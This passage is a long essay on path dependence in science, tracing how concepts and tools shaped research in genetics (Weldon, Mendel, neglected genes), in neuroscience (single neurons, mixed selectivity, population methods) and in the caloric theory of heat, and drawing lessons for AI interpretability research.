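W. F. R. Weldon, an Oxford zoologist who pioneered the statistical study of wild populations, was the most determined of the early critics. In 1902 he published a photograph of peas in every shade from yellow to green and argued that Mendel's two categories concealed most of the variation. He also denied that dominance is a permanent property of a trait, since the same trait could be dominant in one line of plants and not in another, depending on what else the plants had inherited. Mendel had removed such influences by purifying his stocks before he began, so Weldon thought the resulting patterns were informative only about heredity under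 very unusual conditions.

Weldon set out his own view in a manuscript, *Theory of Inheritance*, which he had not finished when he died in 1906, aged 46. According to the Genetics Society's podcast Genetics Unzipped (episode *Greg Radick*), Weldon's side had been starting to gain the advantage. Radick argues that genetics could have developed differently if Weldon had lived, and he devotes a chapter of *Disputed Inheritance* (2023) to this possibility. Textbooks might then begin with variable traits and interacting causes and treat Mendel's peas as a special case.

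There are good reasons to doubt that so much depended on one man. Several botanists had reached Mendel's results independently, and plant breeders wanted uniform, predictable varieties, which Mendelian crosses helped produce. Much of what the statistical school cared about also survived. By about 1910 geneticists could explain continuous variation as the combined effect of many genes, and the two approaches merged into mathematical population genetics in the 1920s and 1930s. Morgan's group accepted Weldon's point about context but used it to argue for his opponents' method. They reasoned that if everything interacts, finding out what one gene does requires holding the rest constant.

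Genetics mainly lost an emphasis, which eminent biologists tried for decades to restore, among them Hermann Muller in the 1930s, Lancelot Hogben in the 1960s and Peter Medawar in 1977. Medawar used the example of phenylketonuria, which follows Mendel's rules but causes no mental disability if the affected child grows up on a diet without the amino acid phenylalanine. These biologists had little effect on the teaching of genetics. Weldon might have failed too, or he might have had a better chance because he would have been arguing before there were any standard textbooks or courses. The second reading assumes that early choices matter more than later ones, and the historical record fits both.

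### A classroom test

Radick and the historian Annie Jamieson tried to test part of the argument by teaching the course that Weldon's successors might have taught. *Genetic Determinism in the Genetics Curriculum* (Jamieson and Radick, 2017) compares two groups of 28 students at the University of Leeds in autumn 2013. One group took the standard introduction to genetics, which starts with Mendel. The other took a new course that covered many of the same topics in a different order. It began with heart disease and the web of causes behind it, used "genes involved in" instead of "genes for", and never mentioned Mendel's peas.

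Before and after the courses, both groups answered questions about how far genes determine what people are like. Each answer scored between −2 and +2, and a higher total meant a stronger belief in the power of genes. The average in the Weldonian group fell from −3.87 to −6.75, a statistically significant change. In the Mendelian group it moved from −4.46 to −4.29, which was not significant. Both groups improved by about one mark out of 16 on a test of basic genetics, so the new course did not seem to leave students with less factual knowledge.

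The comparison has serious weaknesses, most of which Jamieson and Radick list themselves. Students were not randomly assigned to the two groups. The Weldonian group were second-year humanities students who had volunteered to attend nine lectures for £100, while the others were first-year biologists with 33 lectures and a different teacher. The questionnaire was also unreliable. Cronbach's alpha, which indicates whether a set of questions measures one thing, was 0.47 for the questions on determinism, and researchers usually want it above 0.7. Nobody followed up with the students to see whether the effect lasted.

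Another problem is that some students may simply have learned which answers their teachers preferred. The last Weldonian lecture dealt with the problems of genetic determinism, and the course organisers surveyed the students on that subject soon afterwards. The study is reasonable evidence that students who hear about context from the start will mention it afterwards, but very weak evidence about how a different textbook in 1910 would have changed research. In 2020 Radick reported that a larger study, with randomised trials and more than fifty genetics teachers in the United States, was under way.

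### Why familiar genes stay familiar

The evidence of reinforcement is much better at a lower level, in the choice of which genes to study. Isserlin, Bader and colleagues (2011), in *The human genome and drug discovery after a decade*, examined citations for the 518 human protein kinases, a family of enzymes that includes many targets of cancer drugs. Up to 2002, when a full catalogue of the family appeared, 50 kinases had received 84% of the citations. The same 50 received 77% between 2003 and 2008 and 74% in 2009. Sueca-Comes, Rusu and colleagues (2022), in *Looking Under the Lamppost*, repeated the analysis for the years up to 2019. Eight of the ten most cited kinases were still the same, and 80% of the new drugs acted on the same 50.

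This could simply mean that scientists found the important kinases first, so Isserlin and colleagues examined a second family, the 48 nuclear receptors, which respond to hormones and similar molecules. Researchers discovered about 30 of these at roughly the same time in the 1990s, without knowing what they did. Companies tried to make chemical tools for all of them but succeeded only for some. By 2009, each of the 19 most cited receptors had a good tool that anyone could buy, compared with two of the other 29, and interest in a receptor tended to rise when its tool appeared. Since the companies had not favoured particular receptors in advance, this is fairly strong evidence that tools influence what scientists study, although some receptors may have been both easier to make tools for and more important.

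Edwards told The Scientist that the case for making new tools runs into "a circular argument". Funders want to know that a protein matters before they pay for a tool, but researchers need the tool to find out whether the protein matters.

*Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored* (Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues, 2018) extended the analysis to all human protein-coding genes. The 16% of genes that had appeared in a publication by 1991 accounted for 49% of the literature in 2015, so an early gene received, on average, about five times as much attention as a later one. At the rate researchers were taking up new genes, it would take at least five decades to study them all properly. *A longitudinal analysis of function annotations of the human proteome* (Phan, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) found that the attention a protein had received by 2013 closely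 predicted the attention it gained over the following nine years, with a rank correlation of 0.94. *COVID-19 research risks ignoring important host genes due to pre-established research patterns* (2020) reported that research on a new disease also favored genes that were already well studied.

Luck played a part in which genes were studied early, but researchers in the 1980s also chose genes that suited their methods, and some of those are still easier to study. Stoeger and colleagues could predict the number of papers on a gene fairly well from 15 measurable properties, such as the gene's length and how much RNA cells make from it. In *Evolutionary and functional constraints structure human gene research visibility*, Eswaran, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) found that the 500 most studied genes were typically about four times as active as a sample of little-studied ones. The little-studied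 genes also tended to be younger in evolutionary terms and active in fewer tissues, which makes them harder to study in mice or standard cell cultures.

The pattern has persisted even though laboratories can now measure thousands of genes at once. *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline* (Richardson, Tejedor Navarro and colleagues, 2024) found that neglected genes drop out when researchers write up their results. In 148 studies of gene activity, 18,295 genes showed a change in at least one experiment, and 161 of them were named in a title or abstract. An abstract has room for only a few names, but those 161 genes were much better studied than the rest. Fear of being ignored doesn't seem to justify the choice, because papers on less popular genes generally receive more citations. However, this may be because only unusually strong papers on obscure genes get published.

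These studies document how tools, grant applications and habits of writing can keep researchers' attention on the same genes for decades. They don't show that biologists are trapped in the gene concept, because a researcher who moves from a popular kinase to a neglected one still thinks in terms of genes. But the same pressures could also affect a choice between concepts.

### Whether to replace the word

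In *The Century of the Gene* (2000), Keller argued that molecular biology had outgrown the term "gene" and needed new concepts and a new language. Two years later, in her essay for Engelsberg Ideas, she asked for words that describe processes and interactions instead of fixed entities. She granted that the ambiguity of "gene" mostly confuses people outside the field, since working biologists can usually tell from context which kind of gene a colleague means.

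The historians Hans-Jörg Rheinberger and Staffan Müller-Wille argue instead that the gene was useful largely because its meaning stayed loose, which let researchers in different fields work on it without first agreeing on what it was. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supports them. Bateson rejected Morgan's theory that genes lie on chromosomes, yet the two sides could argue about it productively because both identified genes by the results of crosses. Much later, researchers used crosses to locate genes for the development of the fly embryo, then analysed the genes' DNA with molecular methods. A strict definition at any stage might have made these links harder to see. The philosopher Philip Kitcher concluded that a gene is "anything a competent biologist chooses to call a gene".

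Keller also thought that imprecision could be productive, but only until a field has established literal meanings that conflict with each other, and she believed genetics had reached that point. The two views therefore differ on when imprecision stops being productive. Loose definitions did little harm as long as researchers shared a procedure for finding genes, since a cross gives the same result whatever one believes a gene to be. Imprecision did more harm in the phrase "gene for", which was vague about what causes what, because no routine procedure exposed the mistake. This matters for interpretability because the definition of a feature is similarly unsettled.

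Keller's remedy has a poor record. Benzer had good evidence for his three terms, but two of them fell out of use. Gilbert's "intron" and "exon" succeeded within a few years, probably because they named things that had no name yet and people could use them without giving up "gene".

### Applying the four tests

The tests for a historical case give different results for the gene concept, the habit of teaching Mendel first, and the choice of individual genes.

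Some concept of a hereditary unit would probably have emerged anyway, because several people arrived at it independently and breeders had a use for it. There was also little lock-in, since geneticists redefined the gene from something unknown to a position, then to a stretch of DNA and then to a set of pieces, each time within a few years of the evidence. It is also hard to name a better option that they passed over. Weldon offered sound criticisms and a different emphasis, but nothing that would have located a mutation on a chromosome.

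Teaching Mendel first is a better candidate for path dependence. The topics could easily have been taught in a different order, and teachers pass on the order in which they learned them. Switching was also difficult for Jamieson and Radick, who could not write a full replacement for the 33-lecture course in the year they had. The university also considered it unethical to experiment on biology students whose degrees depended on the result. Its caution was reasonable, but it meant that the two courses were never directly compared, and it is still unknown whether the alternative is better.

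For individual genes, there is strong evidence of reinforcement but mixed evidence of lock-in. Three kinases, BRAF, PINK1 and LRRK2, had attracted few publications by 2002. Geneticists then linked each to a human disease, and by 2009 they were among the clearest exceptions to the general pattern. Researchers will evidently study unfamiliar genes when they have a good enough reason. But the neglected kinases included important genes, and nobody knows how many more remain, because researchers have not done the studies needed to find out.

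## Neuroscience: how a concept and an instrument reinforce each other

For most of the twentieth century, neuroscientists could not list the neurons they had neglected, as geneticists can with genes. They found neurons by lowering an electrode into the brain until a cell responded, so cells that stayed silent went unrecorded. Their main concept, the single neuron as the unit of the nervous system, suited an instrument that recorded one neuron at a time. Interpretability has borrowed much from this tradition, including some habits that made sense only because brains are hard to measure.

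### Two readings of the same stain

In 1873 the Italian anatomist Camillo Golgi found a silver stain that turns a few nerve cells black and leaves the rest clear. Earlier dyes had coloured everything, so the cells looked like a tangle. *Circuits and Synapses* quotes a description of the Spanish anatomist Santiago Ramón y Cajal's first view of cortex stained with Golgi's method: "all was clear and plain as a diagram".

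Most anatomists then believed that nerve tissue forms one continuous network. *Cajal's legacy in the digital era* describes Golgi's version, in which the receiving branches of a cell (dendrites) end freely but the outgoing branches (axons) join up. Cajal applied Golgi's stain to the brains of birds in 1888 and concluded that each nerve cell is a separate unit. According to *Cajal and the Spanish Neurological School*, Wilhelm Waldeyer coined the name "neuron" in 1891, and Cajal's view became known as the neuron doctrine. Golgi and Cajal shared the Nobel Prize in 1906. Golgi was still unpersuaded, and *An Important Step in Neuroscience* gives the title of his lecture as "The neuron doctrine—theory and facts". In the 1950s electron microscopes showed gaps between neurons. Cajal was right on the main point, although some neurons do connect directly through tiny channels.

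Golgi and Cajal both used the stain and reached opposite conclusions, so the stain alone was not enough to settle the matter. This fits the argument in *Kuhnian revolutions in neuroscience* (Parker, 2018) that new tools have played only a minor part in the field's conceptual revolutions. Parker's main example is optogenetics, a method of switching neurons on and off with light. It transformed experiments, but several of its leading users agree that it has mostly confirmed or refined ideas neuroscientists already had.

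A tool may do more to sustain a concept than to establish it. Cajal's anatomical evidence showed that neurons are separate cells. During the twentieth century, the neuron doctrine acquired a second claim, that the single neuron is also the unit of function, so that one can understand the brain by finding out what each cell does. Cajal's evidence does not support this second claim, because a unit of structure need not be a unit of function.

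### One electrode, one cell

A neuron signals with brief electrical pulses called spikes, and a fine wire with a bare tip can pick up the spikes of a cell close to it. In 1957 David Hubel described a tungsten electrode well suited to this. Two years later Hubel and Torsten Wiesel published recordings from lightly anaesthetised cats, made in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first area of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes. They had shown the cats spots of light and dark, but the cells responded little. Hubel later recalled that the first cell to respond vigorously did so when they pushed a glass slide into the projector and its edge cast a thin moving shadow across the screen. The cell was responding to the shadow as a line at a particular angle.

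Hubel and Wiesel described each cell by its receptive field, the part of the visual scene where a stimulus changes the cell's firing, and by the pattern that makes it fire most there. Other laboratories could copy the procedure, in which the experimenter finds a cell, tries stimuli until it fires strongly, then varies the best stimulus and plots the results as a tuning curve. A cell might fire 40 times a second for a vertical bar, 20 for a bar tilted by 15 degrees and 2 for a horizontal bar. The experimenter would call it a vertical-line cell and move on to the next.

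The word "feature" came into this work from engineering. Horace Barlow's *Pattern Recognition and the Responses of Sensory Neurons* (1969) recalls how Jerome Lettvin and his associates told electrical engineers in 1959 that cells in the frog's eye each respond to a different pattern. The cells were performing "feature extraction", which engineers were beginning to see as a necessary first step in recognising patterns. Barlow had worked on the same cells and at first did not believe much of it.

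He came round, and in 1972 he gave the single-cell view its most explicit form. Barlow, in *Single Units and Sensation*, stated five "dogmas":

1. To understand nervous function, one needs to look at interactions between cells, rather than at anything larger or smaller.
2. The sensory system represents a stimulus as completely as possible with as few active neurons as possible.
3. The patterns that trigger sensory neurons match regularities in the environment, through experience as well as development.
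4. Perception corresponds to activity in a small selection of high-level neurons, each of which stands for something about as complex as the meaning of a word.
5. The faster such a neuron fires, the more certain it is that its pattern is present.

The fourth dogma makes the single cell a unit of perception as well as anatomy. If it is true, a patient researcher with one electrode can find a meaningful part of the mind.

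The single-cell view was a productive way to begin, whatever it concealed. Neuroscientists found that V1 cells with similar preferred angles lie together in columns, that some cells in a rat's hippocampus fire when the animal is in a particular place, and that some cells in the temporal cortex of monkeys respond to faces. These findings have held up, and Hubel and Wiesel shared a Nobel Prize in 1981.

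### The cells nobody reported

The recording procedure also influenced which cells were studied. According to *Large-scale neural recordings call for new insights to link brain and behavior* (Urai, Doiron and colleagues, 2022), for decades researchers could record only a few cells at once and usually hand-picked ones that responded strongly to whatever they were studying, such as motion or contrast. It was reasonable to move the electrode when a cell did not respond to any bar or spot, but together these decisions filled the literature with cells that had the clear preferences that the theory predicted.

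Bruno Olshausen and David Field estimated how much this left out. In Olshausen's version, *What the other 85% of V1 is doing*, neuroscientists had studied about 40% of the cells in V1, and their models explained 30% to 40% of the variation in those cells' responses. Multiplying the two gives 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.14, so about 85% of what V1 does was unexplained. Olshausen lists five problems with the standard view, starting with biased sampling (electrodes favour neurons with large spikes), biased stimuli and biased theories.

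This calculation is rough because it counts unstudied cells as wholly unexplained, although some may behave like their neighbours, and because the 40% is itself a judgement. But researchers have since been able to check the general idea by recording from thousands of cells without choosing them first. Urai and colleagues describe a study of around 30,000 neurons in mice in which only about 18% of the V1 cells responded to striped patterns. Another group showed mice a wider range of images and found receptive fields in up to 70% of V1 cells. A third recorded about 60,000 neurons with a different method and found many that did not respond to visual stimuli at all. Technology Networks' *Nine out of ten visual neurons don't work the way we thought* reported one such survey as a challenge to Hubel and Wiesel's picture.

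The share of "visual" cells depends on what the animal sees and how the experimenter records, so neither the 18% nor the 70% figure should be taken literally. Mice also rely on vision less than cats and monkeys do. Part of the missing activity turned out to be related to movement rather than images, which researchers could not have discovered in anaesthetised cats. Urai and colleagues report that movements, including fidgets irrelevant to the task, affect activity across much of the mouse brain and can swamp the signals that researchers were looking for.

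### Cells that respond to combinations

A second group of cells did respond, but to combinations of things. Suppose a monkey does two tasks, each with two objects, A and B, and a cell fires at these rates:

| | Object A | Object B |
|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 10 | 2 |
| Task 2 | 2 | 10 |

The cell's average rate is 6 in each task and 6 for each object, so a researcher who tests for a preference between tasks or between objects finds none. Yet the cell carries information about both, because it fires strongly for A in the first task and for B in the second. Neuroscientists call this nonlinear mixed selectivity. If the cell's rate were the sum of a task effect and an object effect, its selectivity would be linear, and the ordinary tests would detect it.

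Such mixed cells could be useful to the brain. Suppose a later neuron should fire for object A in task 1 and object B in task 2, but not for the other two pairings, and it fires only when the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold. It cannot do this if each input cell signals only the task or only the object. The two pairings that should make it fire include each task and each object once, and so do the other two, so both sets of sums add up to the same total whatever the weights. The first two sums therefore cannot both be above the threshold while the other two are below it. Adding the mixed cell as an input lets the neuron fire for only the correct pairings.

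Mattia Rigotti and colleagues showed in 2013 that real brains have this property. They reanalysed recordings from the prefrontal cortex, an area involved in planning and memory, in monkeys that had to remember two objects and the order in which they appeared. In one task the monkeys judged whether a second sequence matched the first, and in the other they picked out the objects by looking at them in the right order. Four objects allowed 12 possible sequences, which made 24 conditions across the two tasks. The researchers altered the data so that no cell had an average preference for either task, and found that a simple decoder could still identify the task from the combined activity of many cells.

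They also counted the ways of dividing the conditions into two groups that a weighted sum of the cells' activity could reproduce. On correct trials the number was close to the maximum, which requires a lot of nonlinear mixing. The number fell when the monkeys made mistakes, although a decoder could still identify the objects they had seen. This suggests that the mixing helps the animals perform the task, but the evidence is a correlation, and a lapse of attention might cause both the errors and the change in activity.

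Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016) note that a large body of experiments had reported cells with mixed selectivity, but that only recent work had pointed out their possible importance. They also argue that something like mixed selectivity had to exist. Training a monkey on one demanding task engages about 40% of randomly sampled prefrontal cells, so if each cell had only one job, the monkey would run out of cells after two or three tasks. *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* describes a population without categories of cell, in which each cell mixes the variables in its own proportions. By 2025, *The prefrontal cortex encodes task-identity information and flexibly adjusts its sensory processes* could introduce mixed selectivity as background knowledge.

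The main obstacle here seems to have been the concept. Rigotti and colleagues used recordings that team members had made for an earlier study, so they didn't need a new electrode. They changed the question from what each cell responds to most to what a downstream neuron could extract from all the cells together.

### From cells to populations

The population doctrine addresses the broader form of that question. It holds that groups of neurons are the basic unit of computation in many parts of the brain. In *The population doctrine revolution in cognitive neurophysiology*, Ebitz and Hayden (2021) wrote that the doctrine was "drawing level" with the single-neuron doctrine and had so far most influenced the study of movement.

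The usual method treats the activity of *n* neurons at one moment as a point in a space with *n* axes, just as interpretability researchers treat a layer's activations. As the animal reaches for something, the point traces a path. The Transmitter explains that such paths often stay within far fewer dimensions than there are neurons, and that neuroscientists call the surface they lie on a neural manifold. Urai and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers recorded about 150 neurons in the nervous system of a leech and found a direction in this space that predicted, earlier than any single neuron did, whether the animal would swim or crawl. The researchers then looked at the cells that contributed most to that direction and found that stimulating one of them could tip the decision towards crawling.

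New recording tools clearly helped. The number of neurons that researchers can record at once has doubled about every 7.4 years, and newer probes and imaging methods have raised it into the thousands. Simultaneous recording also reveals shared changes in activity that no series of single recordings can. If an animal's alertness drifts, hundreds of cells change together, but a researcher who records them one at a time sees only unexplained noise in each.

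However, the idea was old. Donald Hebb had proposed in 1949 that groups of cells work together as assemblies, and *Towards the neural population doctrine* calls the view of populations as the essential unit "a classic idea". For several decades its supporters had few ways to test it, while researchers who studied single cells could publish a result from a few good recordings. The tools therefore seem to have affected which idea researchers could practically work on. Something similar happened with nuclear receptors, where interest followed the chemical tools, although those tools favoured a molecule rather than a concept.

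This looks like what Liebowitz and Margolis, writing about technologies, called second-degree path dependence, because the early choice was reasonable and the better option was not yet practical. The lock-in was not very strong, since many neuroscientists changed their approach once they could record populations of neurons. Mixed selectivity is more troubling because laboratories already had the evidence in their own data.

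Critics of the new doctrine argue that simple tasks may make neural activity look simpler than it is, since a monkey that only ever chooses left or right doesn't need its neurons to vary much in other ways. *Cellular computation and cognition* argues that single cells do far more computing and remembering than standard network models allow. Population methods also have their own instruments and software, which could sustain the new doctrine just as the electrode sustained the old one.

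### A microprocessor on the dissecting table

Neuroscientists rarely know in advance how the system they are studying works, so they cannot easily tell whether a method has given the right answer. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried standard neuroscience methods on a device that engineers understand completely, the microprocessor in an early Atari games console. They used a simulation of its 3,510 switching transistors that was accurate enough to run *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, and they treated the three games as equivalent to an animal's behaviours.

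First they damaged the chip, one transistor at a time, by jamming each in the "on" position and checking whether the game still drew its first picture. Losing any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, losing any one of another 200 stopped two, and losing any one of another 186 stopped just one. Losing any of the rest, nearly half, made no difference. Each transistor performs a small part of a general operation, such as addition, which one game needs at that point and another does not, so none is specific to *Donkey Kong*. A neuroscientist who found 186 cells each essential to a single behaviour might still report that those cells were specific to that behaviour.

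Next they treated each switch from off to on as a spike and plotted tuning curves. A few transistors were strongly tuned to the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although none of those they displayed directly helped set it. Average activity in different regions of the chip showed rhythms much like those in brain recordings, but these rhythms also revealed little about the computation. A statistical method for detecting influence between regions recovered some true connections and missed others. In *Pitfall*, for example, it failed to find that the accumulator, which holds intermediate results, affects the other registers.

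The population method did somewhat better. Jonas and Kording rewrote the activity of all the transistors as a sum of six patterns, a number they chose by hand because it gave the most interpretable results. Some of the patterns matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Both signals are real and important, but knowing about them doesn't explain how the chip adds two numbers. Jonas and Kording concluded that the methods find structure without explaining how the device processes information, and that more data would not fix this.

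Jonas and Kording accept that brains differ from microprocessors, but they see little reason to expect the same methods to work better on brains. A neuron has thousands of inputs where a transistor has three terminals, brains tolerate damage that would stop a chip, and evolution works differently from engineering design. They argue that brains also have modules, rhythms and many types of cell mixed together, and that the chip should be the easier case because it is smaller, has one type of transistor and behaves identically every time.

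A more damaging objection is that the experiment was poor neuroscience. Nobody played the games, and "behaviour" meant reaching the first picture. A good experimenter would design tasks that isolate one operation and follow up clues instead of running each analysis once. Jonas and Kording concede much of this. They accept that the damage would have been easier to interpret if the chip had repeated a single calculation, and that they could have searched for an adder if they had known that chips contain them. The study is still good evidence that a selective response, or a part whose removal stops a behaviour, can mislead a researcher who lacks the right concept for what the part does. Because of these weaknesses, though, it doesn't show that neuroscientists could never understand the chip.

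### What interpretability took over

These methods will sound familiar to anyone who has read about interpretability. In *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, Sharkey sets out the inheritance item by item. From neuroscience and connectionism come the ideas that a network represents things, that a representation can be spread over many units, that several can lie on top of one another and add together (which Paul Smolensky had worked out by 1990), and that later stages build abstract representations from simpler ones. The methods and standards correspond too:

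| In neuroscience | In interpretability |
|---|---|
| Hubel and Wiesel looked for the stimulus that made a cell fire most | Researchers collect the inputs that activate a unit most |
| Experimenters burn, cool or stimulate tissue and observe the effect | Researchers remove or change activations and observe the effect |
| Sparse coding and related methods reduce recordings to simpler parts | The same methods reduce activations to simpler parts |
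| A cell that responds to Jennifer Aniston made a notable paper in 2005 | A unit that responds to Donald Trump featured in one in 2021 |

Similarities between the methods of interpretability and neuroscience do not prove that one field influenced the other, because anyone faced with an unknown device would try different inputs and break parts of it, whether or not they had heard of Hubel and Wiesel. Sparse coding is better evidence of influence because it is so specific. Barlow's second dogma was that the brain uses few active neurons for each stimulus. In 1996 Olshausen and Field turned this idea into an algorithm that learned from photographs and produced patterns resembling the receptive fields of V1 cells. The sparse autoencoder is a recent, related method. Hubel and Wiesel's account of vision also influenced the design of the first convolutional networks, the type that Olah and colleagues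 studied. Finding line and curve detectors in such networks is therefore not quite independent support for the neuroscience.

Sharkey also argues that interpretability took only some ideas from neuroscience. Neuroscientists had observed mixed selectivity since perhaps 1998, but the first report he knows of similar neurons in deep artificial networks is from 2016, and Olah emphasised the difficulty only in 2018. Sharkey calls this a "curious deviation" from a view already widely held in neuroscience. His case is weaker if one counts from when neuroscientists recognised the importance of these cells. Rigotti and colleagues published in 2013, and three years later Fusi and colleagues still described the recognition as recent, which would put interpretability only a few years behind. In a reply to a comment on his essay, Sharkey estimated that knowing more neuroscience would have saved the field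 some time, though not a huge amount.

The two fields also interpret mixing differently. Many neuroscientists regard it as useful in itself, because it lets a later neuron pick out combinations. In interpretability, under the superposition hypothesis, it is mostly a side effect of packing many features into few neurons, and researchers try to undo it. Each account could be true of some neurons. But a method that separates every mixed response into single-meaning parts tends to hide cases in which the combination itself is useful, much as averaging hides the cell in the example above.

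### A brain that researchers can read completely

The comparison is limited because an interpretability researcher can record every unit of a network on every input, alter any of them, undo the change and run the same input again with an identical result. The researcher doesn't have to pick cells by ear or miss the majority that are mostly silent. Urai and colleagues estimate that recording every neuron in a mouse's brain is between two decades and a century away. Interpretability research can therefore avoid the biases that came from the electrode, but researchers can still introduce a similar bias by publishing the units that are easiest to interpret.

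Complete access also lets researchers judge the borrowed concepts more fairly. When a neuroscientist fails to explain a brain, the data may be at fault. Adam Shai, commenting on Sharkey's essay, suggested that the limited progress on artificial networks, where experiments are easy, is weak evidence that the framework is wrong. Sharkey agreed that it might be wrong but thought current ideas were closer to the right framework than Shai did. The microprocessor study lends some support to Shai's view, since Jonas and Kording also had complete access and their methods still fell short.

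The focus on activations is the clearest candidate for a habit that has outlived its reason. Neuroscientists mostly study the activity of cells rather than the strengths of the connections between them, and Sharkey suspects that this is partly because synapses are much harder to measure. In an artificial network the connections are the weights, which anyone with the file can read exactly, yet most interpretability research still concentrates on activations. Sharkey's own method, parameter decomposition, starts from the weights instead. But there are good reasons to start with activations. They change with the input, so researchers can match them to words or images, whereas a weight on its own means very little. The field's founders also studied weights, and Olah and colleagues read the curve-detecting algorithm directly from them. They found this much harder wherever neurons had several meanings,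 and researchers may have returned to activations partly because of that difficulty and not just out of habit.

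## Physics: how a false picture can succeed and a sound rival can be shut out

Geneticists still speak of genes and neuroscientists of neurons because both units turned out to correspond to something real. For decades, physicists based their explanation of heat on a fluid called caloric, which does not exist, yet the explanation gave them correct and important results. In the following century, most physicists came to believe that nothing more definite underlies the probabilities in quantum mechanics, partly because they thought a mathematical proof had ruled out the alternative. David Bohm published a working version of the alternative in 1952, but few people took it seriously for about forty years.

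### The heat fluid

Supporters of the caloric theory pictured heat as an almost weightless fluid, called caloric, whose particles repel each other, so that it spreads from hot bodies to cold ones. They held that it could not be created or destroyed. Some of it was "sensible", which warmed a thermometer, and some was "latent", which stayed hidden in the substance. On this view, melting ice takes in heat without getting warmer because the caloric becomes latent, and a gas heats up under compression because the pressure squeezes latent caloric out.

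Pierre-Simon Laplace used the last of these ideas to correct Isaac Newton's calculation of the speed of sound, which depends on how strongly air resists compression. Newton assumed that air stays at the same temperature while a sound wave passes, so compressing it by 1% raises its pressure by 1%. This gives a speed of about 280 metres per second at 0°C, well below the measured value. Laplace reasoned that compression releases caloric, which has no time to escape before the wave has passed. The air warms, and its pressure rises by about 1.4%, which is 1.4 times as much as Newton assumed. The speed is proportional to the square root of this factor, so it becomes 280 × √1.4, or about 331 metres per second, which is correct.

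The French engineer Sadi Carnot used the caloric fluid to find a limit on the efficiency of engines. *Classical Thermodynamics Revisited* (2020) explains that he compared caloric flowing from a hot boiler to a cold condenser with water falling over a wheel. A water wheel doesn't use up water, so Carnot assumed in his 1824 book that all the heat leaving the boiler arrives at the condenser.

Suppose the boiler is at 400 kelvin (127°C) and the condenser at 300 kelvin (27°C). The best possible engine gets 250 joules of work from every 1,000 joules of heat that leave the boiler. This figure comes from a later formula, but Carnot's argument doesn't depend on it. The engine can also run backwards, using 250 joules of work to return 1,000 joules of heat to the boiler. A better engine that got 300 joules of work from the same heat could drive the first engine backwards. All the caloric would be back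 where it started, with 50 joules of work left over, and the pair could repeat this forever. Carnot considered perpetual motion impossible, so he concluded that no engine can beat the ideal one, whether it runs on steam or air, and that the limit depends only on the two temperatures.

His conclusion is correct and became part of the foundation of thermodynamics. According to *Reflections of Sadi Carnot* (2025), no other theory of heat before thermodynamics dealt with the relation between heat and work.

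### What Clausius kept

The fluid picture made it hard to notice that engines consume heat. In the example, only 750 joules reach the condenser because the other 250 have become work, which could not happen if caloric were indestructible. Physicists had evidence against the fluid well before they gave it up. In the 1790s, Count Rumford found that boring a cannon produced more heat than the metal could have contained as a fluid. *Ludwig Boltzmann, Transport Equation and the Second Law* describes how Julius Robert von Mayer and James Joule later established that heat is a form of energy. In 1848, William Thomson, the future Lord Kelvin, still thought that converting heat into work was probably impossible.

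Carnot himself had doubts. *A critique of Sadi Carnot's work and a mathematical theory* (2013) quotes his remark that the foundation "does not appear to be of unquestionable solidity", although he also wrote that nobody had ever questioned the conservation of caloric. He left notes when he died in 1832, and according to *A simple model for Carnot heat engines* (2008), he had worked out in them that heat and work are equivalent. Thomson and Rudolf Clausius, who rebuilt the theory, never had access to these notes.

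From 1850 Clausius kept Carnot's sound claims that an engine must pass heat from a hot body to a cold one and that the limit depends only on their temperatures. He dropped the false claim that the amount of heat stays the same. Dropping it undermined Carnot's proof. The imaginary better engine takes 1,000 joules from the boiler, turns 300 into work and releases 700 to the condenser. The ideal engine, running backwards on 250 joules of work, draws 750 joules from the condenser. The 50 joules of spare work come from heat in the condenser, so no energy is created.

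Clausius repaired the proof with a new premise, that heat never passes from a colder body to a hotter one without some other change. If the better engine uses all 300 joules of its work to run a slightly larger ideal engine in reverse, the ideal engine draws 900 joules from the condenser and delivers 1,200 to the boiler. Overall, 200 joules have moved from cold to hot and nothing else has changed, which contradicts the new premise.

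Clausius also found the quantity that an ideal engine does conserve, which he later named entropy. It is the heat divided by the temperature at which it moves, so the boiler loses 1,000 / 400 = 2.5 and the condenser gains 750 / 300 = 2.5. *A simple model for Carnot heat engines* suggests that Carnot's "calorique" was really entropy, which would mean he was right all along. *2024 'Key Reflections' on the 1824 Sadi Carnot's 'Reflexions'* (2025) rejects this kind of reading, and for a good reason. If 1,000 joules leak from the boiler to the condenser without driving an engine, the amount of heat stays the same, as caloric should, but entropy rises from 2.5 to 3.3.

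Much of the vocabulary of caloric theory outlived the theory. Physicists still speak of latent heat and heat capacity, though a body doesn't contain heat as a jug contains water, and they still measure heat by calorimetry. Myrvold (2019), in *It would be possible to do a lengthy dialectical number on this*, warns that surviving vocabulary can mislead in both directions. A field can keep a word while its theory changes radically, or drop a word while most of the theory continues. Interpretability researchers still use the word "feature", but its meaning has already shifted since 2020, so the word's survival is weak evidence that the original idea was right.

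### Whether the successes depended on the fluid

Philosophers use caloric theory to test an argument by Larry Laudan. He pointed out that many successful theories of the past were false, and inferred that the success of today's theories is poor evidence that they are true. Stathis Psillos replied that the successes of caloric theory came from parts of it that later physicists kept. Laplace's calculation of the speed of sound, for instance, requires only that quick compression warms air and that the heat has no time to escape, both of which are still true if heat is energy.

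Chang (2002) argues in *Preservative Realism and Its Discontents* that the historical record doesn't support this defence, because beliefs about caloric as a material substance were central to the theory's successes. His argument gains support from Whewell, who wrote in his history of the sciences in 1858 that Laplace's hypothesis depended entirely on heat being material and was inconsistent with any theory of heat as vibration.

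Psillos and Chang are partly answering different questions. One is which premises a result needs, and the other is which premises led somebody to it. Psillos has the better answer to the first question for the speed of sound, and Chang seems to have the better answer to the second. Carnot's limit is harder for Psillos, because the original proof used a false premise that Clausius had to replace. The correct parts of a theory are also much easier to pick out after its successor has arrived. Carnot had doubts about the foundation of his theory but could not have known in 1824 which of his claims would survive. The dispute continues, and Cañas (2025), in *Metahistorical reasoning and philosophical disagreement*, argues that basic standards of historical accuracy are strong enough to help decide it.

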